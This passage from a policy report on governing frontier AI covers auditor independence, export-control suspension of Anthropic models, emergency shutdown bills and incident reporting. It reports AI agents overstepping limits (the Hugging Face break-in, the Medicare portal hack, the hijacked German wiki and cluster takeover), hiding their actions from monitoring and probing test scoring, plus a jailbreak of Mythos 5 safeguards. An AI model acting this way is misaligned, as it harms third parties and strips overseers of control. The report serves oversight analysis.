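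In November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and considering going ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to her changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report on the new version, which would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, meaning that a company's AI does most of the work of developing its successors. The bill would also expand incident reporting and override only state laws that were less strict. The new audit duty could be valuable because a company whose models improve one another may change too fast for six-monthly reports to stay current. It is unclear from Politico's account whether Trahan would change the thresholds or add a duty to correct problems.

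### State laws and voluntary arrangements

Illinois has already passed a law, SB 315, that requires outside audits of large developers. According to Latham & Watkins, the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect. The law firm Akerman explains that the auditors will check whether companies follow their own stated protocols. The Illinois audit is therefore more like the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit than that Act's IVO assessment, and a company with a weak framework could pass it.

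California took nearly the opposite approach when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September. SB 813 creates an official designation for expert auditors, but no developer has to hire one. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to work out who qualifies for the designation and when an auditor should lose it. A company may pay its designated auditor market rates, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. If someone later sues the company, a court may consider that an audit took place, but the audit doesn't decide the case. AB 1405 creates a wider state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, according to CIO Dive.

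An earlier version of SB 813 would have had a seven-member commission publish both minimum and more demanding standards for AI systems, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The legislature removed the commission. Under the enacted law, the state agency will instead develop criteria for IVOs, with input from working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law could still be useful elsewhere, for instance if a developer chose a California-designated IVO for its Illinois audit. Virginia has only ordered officials to study whether an IVO system is feasible, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

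The two-page White House accord of 29 September has no legal force. It sets out four layers of control, Infosecurity Magazine reports. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks both, and a committee of independent directors receives all the reports and makes sure managers fix the problems. This is a sensible structure for a company that wants to find its own mistakes, but no public official has a right to see the reports, and the directors' main legal duties are to the company.

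The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees advantages in what appears to be the same document under a different title. It likes the freedom to choose an auditor without a government licence, because licensing can become rigid. It also thinks the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that broke its public promise. But it points out that the accord doesn't bind a new developer that never signed, and that nobody has defined the possible sanctions. That leaves the executive wide discretion over whom to punish and how, which Cato considers open to abuse. A statute with stated penalties and access to the courts should appeal on this point even to people who generally distrust regulators.

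Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Nearly all American brokerage firms that deal with the public must belong to FINRA, a private non-profit organisation. FINRA writes rules, examines members with its own staff, and can fine them or expel them from the industry. A public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and hears appeals.

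A broker can't replace FINRA with a more lenient regulator or withhold fees after an unfavorable examination, which is an advantage over hiring an auditor. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, whereas a similar AI body might depend on five or six, all with an interest in modest rules. Compulsory membership also doesn't guarantee good examinations. In 2009, FINRA's own review found that it had received several credible warnings between 2003 and 2005 about a huge fraud at the Stanford group of companies, years before the fraud collapsed.

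| Arrangement | Who picks the examiner | Who pays | Who sees the report | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit (bill) | The developer; no licence needed | The developer, but not by result | The developer; officials and the public get redacted copies, though one clause also seems to give officials the full text | The developer may face penalties for not following its framework |
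| FRONTIER Act, IVO (bill) | The developer, from a licensed list | Presumably the developer; regulations would cover conflicts of interest | The developer and Under Secretary in full; the public in part | A written response within 14 days; possible extra assessment or emergency order |
| Illinois SB 315 (law; audits from 2028) | The developer; no licence system | Presumably the developer | The developer in full; the state in redacted form | State penalties if the developer has broken the law |
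| California SB 813 (law; audits optional) | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer may pay, but not by result | Whoever the parties agree on; IVOs report yearly to the state on their methods | Nothing automatic; a court may consider the audit |
| FINRA (existing model for Hassabis's proposal) | Nobody; FINRA's staff examine all members | Member firms, through compulsory fees | FINRA, with SEC oversight | Fines, suspension or expulsion |
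| White House accord (voluntary) | The developer | Presumably the developer | A committee of the developer's board | The committee sees that managers act |

OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act in September, the first time it had supported a federal requirement for third-party assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Its support makes a law more likely, but it is also what one would expect if the company thought it could easily accept auditors it chose.

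### When the company pays its examiner

An auditor that depends on its client's money may see what the client wants it to see. Suppose an IVO earns $20 million a year from each of three developers. It finds a serious flaw at one of them and thinks there is an even chance of losing that client if it reports the flaw. Reporting would then cost it an expected $10 million a year. If it keeps quiet and the flaw comes to light, it loses its licence and all $60 million. It therefore expects to make more money by keeping quiet if it thinks the chance of discovery is below one in six.

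A regulator can change that calculation by making discovery more likely or by preventing the client from dismissing the auditor. An experiment in Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), did both. Polluting factories in the state had to hire a private environmental auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

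The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which honest mistakes wouldn't explain. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The plants they audited also cut pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the worst polluters. The owners evidently polluted less once they expected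 an accurate report.

This is strong evidence that payment and selection can corrupt an audit, because chance decided which plants got the new system. However, the new system changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The auditors were also measuring smoke, and an engineer could repeat the measurement a few weeks later. But if a second expert disagreed with an IVO about whether a company's safeguards were adequate, that wouldn't prove the IVO had been dishonest. Repeat checks would work best on narrower claims, such as whether monitoring software covered every internal agent.

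The FRONTIER Act includes part of the Gujarat remedy. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, and regulations would have to address IVOs' conflicts of interest and sources of funding. But the bill wouldn't assign IVOs to developers or pay them from a common fund, and nothing in its section on IVOs would stop a company from replacing a strict IVO with a more lenient one. Congress could add assignment and still use private expertise by having the Under Secretary choose from IVOs with the right skills and collect a compulsory fee from the developer. This would somewhat reduce competition, since IVOs would no longer have to attract clients, and officials could misuse the power by sending the harshest IVO to a company they disliked. Random assignment among qualified IVOs would reduce that danger.

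Financial auditing shows what happens when lawmakers let companies pay their own auditors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress let companies keep paying their auditors, but it barred auditors from selling many other services to the same clients and required independent directors to choose the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Of the audits the board reviewed in 2023, 46% had at least one case in which the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board picks many riskier audits on purpose, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Financial auditors still leave serious gaps in their evidence despite long experience,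 detailed standards and a regulator, and AI auditors have little of any of these.

The lesson for AI is to inspect the auditors routinely. The Under Secretary's power to order an extra assessment could be used for this, but the bill sets no minimum number of checks, and an official short of staff might use the power only after something had gone wrong. The ban on selling other services has a parallel in the FRONTIER Act, which would bar a large developer's yearly auditor from having a financial interest in the developer, and the developer from having one in the auditor. It is unclear whether that would cover an arrangement such as Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic.

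Letting evaluators speak publicly could provide some protection. Anthropic's own policy proposal, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, would have an evaluator publish a review of the developer's risk report, including whether the redactions were appropriate and whether the evaluator disagreed with any key claim. An evaluator that signed a favorable review before a disaster would struggle to win business from anyone who cared about its reputation. But in October, Anthropic was seeking much tighter control over publication, according to the Reuters report described earlier.

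An IVO market would also be small, with perhaps half a dozen large developers as customers. An IVO might not survive losing one of them, and the government could run short of examiners if even one IVO closed or lost its licence. Accounting has had a version of this problem since Andersen's collapse left four giant firms. In 2005, prosecutors settled a case over illegal tax shelters with KPMG, one of the four, without a conviction, and many observers thought they feared reducing the number to three. An Under Secretary with only two licensed IVOs would hesitate to revoke a licence for the same reason. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report each year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

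## Legal powers to block, suspend or shut down a system

An inspector or auditor who finds that a model is dangerous still needs someone with the legal power to stop it. By early December 2026, Congress had not given any agency that power over frontier models specifically, although members had proposed several versions. In June, however, the Commerce Department used an export law to issue an order that led Anthropic to take two of its models offline.

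### How export controls took two models offline

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department informed Anthropic by letter that it would need a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* calls this an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a single company that it needs an export licence for a particular item. The letter relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies. The department didn't have to publish a rule or invite comments first.

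American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export". The letter therefore covered foreigners living in the country, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised other AI companies to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality.

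The order reportedly came after Amazon gave the administration a report on a jailbreak that bypassed Mythos 5's safeguards, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). The jailbreak made the White House worry about Chinese access. The public couldn't check this reasoning because the government had not released the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) pointed out.

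Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff, after deciding there were adequate safeguards against the model reaching the wrong people. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which called the whole arrangement ad hoc. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the licence requirement, Lutnick dropped it for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic said in a notice quoted by Willison (2026) that it would start restoring access the next day.

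The Claude Fable 5 case shows that the US executive branch can already get a model off the market within hours. Outsiders can't easily judge whether it should have done so, because the government didn't publish its evidence. According to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

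### Review before release

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which seemed to rule out compulsory licences for AI models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs officials to design a voluntary scheme for examining models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government systems, uses a classified threshold to decide which models the scheme covers. Developers of those models can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

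Officials who found something alarming could share their assessment with the developer, but the order gives them no power to delay the release. The order also states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. This doesn't affect any licensing power in other laws, so the Commerce Department could demand an export licence ten days later without breaching the order.

An earlier draft included a request for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump had planned to sign a similar order on 21 May but did not because he feared it would harm American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

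The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would make security reviews of some AI models compulsory before release. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model and information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model.

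If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. This stops officials from blocking a model by doing nothing, but an understaffed agency would approve models by default. The workload could be heavy, because the duty would apply again after each substantial modification. If a developer made one such change a month and every review took 30 days, the NSA would always be reviewing that company's models, and customers would get each improvement a month late. The workload and the delays would therefore depend heavily on how the regulations defined "substantial".

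Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. That is plausible for weapons, where the most relevant knowledge is often classified. However, the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it might want to use the abilities it was reviewing. A statute could limit what the agency may do with a model it receives for testing.

### Orders to stop a model already in use

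A review before release can't deal with a danger that appears later, or with a model that a company never releases. For such cases, the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would apply to every frontier developer, including those too small to need a yearly audit.

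Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. This requires only a preliminary determination of imminent risk, and if the danger is too urgent to wait, the Secretary can skip the usual notice and chance to fix the problem. The company has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide and must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest. Before then, the Secretary may replace it with a final order, which requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew the final order any number of times but must make a new finding each time.

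The Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary chooses, would decide whether the Secretary's own order was justified. Courts could review a provisional order only after a final order was issued, unless the company claimed that the power itself was unconstitutional. An 18-day suspension like the one in June could therefore begin and end without any judge looking at the evidence.

"Adequate evidence" is a low standard, but a much higher one could defeat the purpose of an emergency power. Suppose that suspending a model would cost the developer and its customers $2 billion and prevent a possible $100 billion disaster (both figures are invented). The suspension is worth its cost if the chance of the disaster is above 2%. If the law required officials to prove that the disaster was more likely than not, they could not suspend the model when the chance was between 2% and 50%, even though doing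 so would be worth the cost. But a low standard also makes it easier for officials to invent a pretext, so it matters more that a review follows quickly.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require companies to maintain the technical means to stop a model, cut off users and suspend particular accounts. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency, could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such an incident could be unintended behaviour that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage. It could also be a harmless event in which a system resisted shutdown, hid its actions from monitoring software or pursued a goal nobody had given it.

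The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It also tells the department to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. These steps would be useful if a hospital or power company depended on the model. But an order could continue indefinitely because the bill sets no expiry date.

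On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which they still had to turn into a bill. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would give the government emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". It would also require safety frameworks and incident reports and let states pass stronger rules, and its sponsors promise due process.

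The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go furthest. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it as "forthcoming legislation" on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) described the bill's support in Congress as unclear.

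*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor might argue that some existing models qualify, while a developer could point to the many jobs those models still do badly. The summary gives no test for deciding between them. This gap is serious because a person who breaks the ban could face 20 years in prison and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution.

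The table compares all these powers. A dash marks a point that the sponsors' summary or MeriTalk's account leaves open.

| Power and status | Trigger | Decision-maker | Standard of proof | Time limit | Appeal | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls (existing law) | Foreign access that officials think threatens national security | Commerce Department | None published in the June case | None in the June case | Very limited court review | 20 years in prison; fines |
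| Executive Order 14409 (signed June 2026; voluntary) | Developer offers a model for review | NSA director decides which models count | Classified threshold | Up to 30 days of access | None needed, since developers may refuse | None |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | First release, or release after a substantial modification | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | — | 30 days, plus 30 | — | — |
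| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Preliminary determination; written finding for a final order | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | Hearing in the department; court after a final order | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | The Secretary's determination | None | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | $20 million a day |
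| SAFE AI Act (outline) | Serious and immediate danger | — | — | — | Due process promised | Civil penalties |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (summary) | Superintelligence; any advanced development during the pause | New federal agency | — | Permanent ban; pause until rules exist | — | "Corporate death penalty"; 20 years in prison |

### Testing the powers on the July break-in

The Hugging Face break-in is a useful test of what each power would cover, although none of the bills was law at the time.

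OpenAI never planned to release the research model mainly responsible, so neither form of pre-release review would have applied. The executive order would have let OpenAI ask whether the model crossed the NSA's threshold, but the access it describes comes before a planned release to partners. The American AI Security Act would require a review only before release. OpenAI could have run the same test on the same day under either the order or the act.

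Export controls apply to unreleased models, since the June letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees. A similar letter to OpenAI would have disrupted its research, but an American employee could still have started the agents. The letter would have restricted who could use the model, and the danger in this case had little to do with who was using it.

The FRONTIER Act expressly covers internal use, so its emergency power could reach the model if training used more than 10²⁶ operations. It is less clear whether the model meets the catastrophic-risk threshold, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The actual harm fell far short of that. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data, and nobody is known to have been hurt.

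However, the bill's test is a foreseeable and material risk of harm on that scale, so the Secretary wouldn't have to wait for the harm to happen. The agents' behaviour fits two of the bill's categories, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control. The Secretary could have added that Hugging Face distributes models and data to many other organisations, so malicious files planted there could spread widely. OpenAI could have replied that its agents were mainly trying to learn how a test was scored, as METR later concluded, and that it had already quarantined the model.

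A provisional order would probably have been defensible for the few days it took to confirm that no agents were still running. A 90-day final order would have been much harder to justify once OpenAI had deactivated the model. The damage did not meet the threshold, and whether the risk met it would have depended on evidence that officials didn't have at the time.

The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act presented it as a response to this incident, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Yet the bill excludes events within "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began during an internal test. The government could argue that the agents left the test when they entered another company's servers, especially as the bill describes red-teaming as done in a controlled environment,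 while OpenAI could argue that everything the agents did was part of an evaluation that went wrong. Congress could settle this by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

If the government won that argument, it wouldn't need to show much damage, because the agents had hidden their actions and pursued goals OpenAI hadn't intended. The bill would probably also cover the unreleased model, since OpenAI earns enough from its other products to qualify. It would not cover a developer that sold nothing, however dangerous its internal models were.

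The Sanders-Casar agency would monitor advanced systems at every stage and supervise the removal of abilities such as conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. It could therefore have acted on a research model, and the proposed pause might have prevented OpenAI from training it. The pause would give the broadest protection of these proposals, but it would also stop a great deal of harmless work. In announcing the SAFE AI Act, its sponsors didn't specify whether its emergency authority would cover internal use.

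Timing would have limited all of these powers. Until OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, no official would have known which company to order to stop. An order after that could have kept OpenAI from restarting the model, but it would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

### What a shutdown order can reach

A shutdown is easiest when the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls or rents, because the model needs those computers to produce every answer. The developer can stop the programs that run the model, revoke customers' access keys, and block staff from restarting it. An agent has to call the model before each new step, so it stops too.

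Some of a model's effects may continue after it is shut down. If an agent has already installed a program on someone else's server, that program can keep running without the model. A shutdown order also has to cover every copy of the model, including backups, test versions and copies on the computers of cloud companies that sell access to it. An order under the FRONTIER Act would bind anyone who knows about it and acts together with the developer, which could include a cloud company. Unless its terms provided otherwise, the order would also cover modified versions, and new models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs.

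Stopping a model is harder if its agents have taken over the machines it runs on, as some did with a research cluster at OpenAI in July. The developer might then have to disconnect the machines from the network or cut their power. The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials check compliance through logs and on-site inspections. It would also require the company to preserve the weights and activity records, since an operator in a hurry might otherwise delete evidence of what went wrong.

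Once a model's weights are public, an order can do little. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Deleting the original has no effect on the copies, and the developer may not know how many there are or who holds them. The same is true of stolen weights.

An order could still make the developer stop distributing the file, and a government could ask cloud companies not to run the model. This might slow its spread, since the largest models need expensive hardware. But people can compress models to run on fewer chips, and an American order doesn't bind someone abroad. Intervening is therefore most useful before a developer publishes a model's weights. Officials could use the FRONTIER Act at that point if they thought a planned release created an imminent catastrophic risk, but only the American AI Security Act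 would require them to examine the model before release.

### The danger of political misuse

The Cato Institute thinks the government already has too much power to stop AI models. In its view, a president can declare a model dangerous without meeting published criteria, giving reasons or allowing an appeal, and the public has to take the government's word for it. A president could use that power against a company over its politics, for example by calling its model "too woke" or accusing the model of spreading misinformation.

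Cato's best evidence is the June case. Cato also cites Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, who said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that didn't "cooperate". A company that hears this may make "voluntary" commitments because it fears what will happen if it refuses. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call the wider practice of governing companies through the president's own powers "presidential regulation".

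The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action. A company can still claim in court that an order violates the Constitution, although the case could easily outlast the order. Cato therefore slightly overstates the problem when it says that a company cannot go to court.

One constitutional claim would concern free speech. Cato argues that people use AI for many kinds of expression that the First Amendment protects, so an order against a general-purpose model restricts far more than dangerous uses. A federal appeals court gave this claim some support in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over export controls on encryption software, when it held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Model weights may be different because people don't write or read them to communicate. An order that restricted only a model's hacking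 abilities would be easier to defend than one that withdrew the whole model, and much easier than one based on the opinions in its output.

Some supporters of regulation share these objections. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the AI Kill Switch Act, says penalties must not depend on "political whims".

### Limits on the power to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act contains more protections against misuse than the other proposals, though several have gaps. Before making a final finding, officials must apply any methods the Secretary has published for assessing imminent risk, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any. Congress could require public criteria for which abilities are dangerous and what kinds of evidence count, while letting officials keep the test questions secret.

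The bill also requires the Secretary to publish any final order, including its factual basis and what would end it, and to justify any redactions. Provisional orders go to congressional committees within three days, but the Secretary doesn't have to tell the public about them. A short public notice when a provisional order begins would prevent another suspension like June's, in which customers lost a product and the government didn't release the order.

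Expiry dates force officials to reconsider their orders. The Secretary also couldn't issue a second provisional order on the same facts, so officials couldn't prolong an emergency by reissuing the order. Final orders still need to be renewable because some problems take a long time to fix. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after its second crash. A renewable 90-day order would allow a suspension of that length, but officials would have to justify it several times.

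The AI Kill Switch Act gives companies better access to the courts. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and no response within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order without waiting for a final version. Congress could combine this with the FRONTIER Act's expiry dates and let a judge examine even a provisional order within days. The order could stay in force during the review, so that court delays didn't allow a dangerous model to restart.

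To stop officials from avoiding its procedure by using another law, the FRONTIER Act would make its emergency power the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). But the rule applies only when officials give that risk as their reason. They could describe the same worry as a problem of foreign access and use export controls again, without a hearing or an expiry date. To close that route, Congress would have to apply the same limits to any export order that in practice takes a model away from American users.

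## Incident reports, whistleblowers and liability

Officials can't order a company to stop a dangerous system until they learn that something has gone wrong. In the summer of 2026, they learned this mostly from the companies, sometimes months late. A government can require developers to report accidents, protect employees who report problems the company doesn't, and let victims sue. Lawsuits also reveal information, because American courts can make a company hand over internal documents. But the victim first has to know whom to sue.

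### What developers have to report

The table compares the main reporting rules. It draws on *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI developers.

| Rule | What the developer must report | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from unauthorised access to its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get around controls | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if someone is in imminent danger |
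| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | State officials | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice (enforceable since August 2026) | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The AI Office | 2 days |
| | A serious cybersecurity breach | The AI Office | 5 days |
| | A death | The AI Office | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The AI Office | 15 days |

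The European code also requires signatories to send an update at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and then a final report that explains the root cause. In California, a large developer that fails to report can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is small next to these companies' revenue.

In most cases, the California definition requires injury or catastrophic damage. Deception by a model can qualify without either, but only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer may therefore have no duty to report a break-in that injures nobody, even if it reveals a serious weakness.

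Aviation regulators learn a lot from near misses. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and other aviation workers, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't penalise an unintended violation if the person reports it within ten days. A similar policy might lead to more reports of AI incidents, though leniency is easier to justify for a pilot who made a mistake than for a company that saved money on monitoring.

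### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It retrieved non-public data from the portal and read parts of the server's internal files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information.

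The timeline below comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which is based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament in November. The timeline uses Australian time, which puts the breach early on 19 June.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing old test and training runs | 54 |
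| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

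If the reporting periods had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August under the New York rule, by 17 August under the European rule for serious cybersecurity breaches, and by 27 August under the California rule. It missed even the last of these dates by two weeks. But probably none of the rules covered the breach.

SB 53 was already in force, but the incident probably didn't meet its definition, because nobody was hurt and there is no public sign that the agent deceived OpenAI. The New York law had not yet taken effect, and it probably wouldn't have covered the incident either, for the same reason. The European category for cybersecurity breaches fits best, but only if the breach was "serious", and Services Australia rated its impact as low. The EU's rules also may not apply, because the breach happened outside Europe and, as described earlier, it is disputed whether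 they cover models still in testing.

A timely report would have gone to officials in California, New York or Brussels, and none of these rules sets a deadline for telling the victim. Australia is considering its own mandatory reporting law, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Such a law should probably require developers to notify the affected organisation as soon as they have good reason to suspect a breach, through a channel that someone monitors day and night.

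The government was slow too. Services Australia's news of the breach took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides agreed. Officials can have their own reasons for keeping an incident quiet, so a reporting law also needs a rule on when the public must be told.

No reporting deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the breach. It discovered the breach in a review that followed the Hugging Face break-in. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day using AI models to search its records for similar cases, and it had notified more than 100 organisations around the world. A reporting duty therefore works much better alongside a duty to monitor what agents do outside the company, and inspectors could check that the company does this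 monitoring.

### What employees can disclose, and to whom

When a company finds an incident and doesn't disclose it, outsiders may depend on its employees to learn about it. A swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in 2026, and the company confirmed it only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees said that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to say nothing. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that denial doesn't cover executives.

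SB 53 gives the most protection to California employees whose job includes assessing or managing risk. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. They can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to investigate. The developer may not retaliate or use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates on their response to a report.

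An older labour law protects other California employees if they reasonably believe their information shows a legal violation. Such violations include a developer breaking its own published safety framework, which SB 53 makes binding. But an engineer with no role in risk management who reports a danger that neither the law nor the framework forbids would have much weaker protection than a colleague on the risk team who reports the same thing.

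Employees whose contracts fall under EU law have had enforceable whistleblower protection since August 2026, and the EU's AI Office accepts reports online. This does little for the many employees of frontier developers who work in the United States. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have turned leading state protections into a national standard, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress that would also protect whistleblowers but would override some state laws on incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

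SB 53's list of protected recipients doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators, so the OpenAI employees who spoke to Reuters about the wiki used a channel that worked but that the law doesn't protect. The two former employees who believe OpenAI dismissed them over their communications with evaluators would have a similar problem if they relied on SB 53.

Money can also keep people quiet. In 2024, departing OpenAI employees found that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign, even though the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After press reports, OpenAI apologised, said it would not take back anyone's earned shares and released most former employees from the promise.

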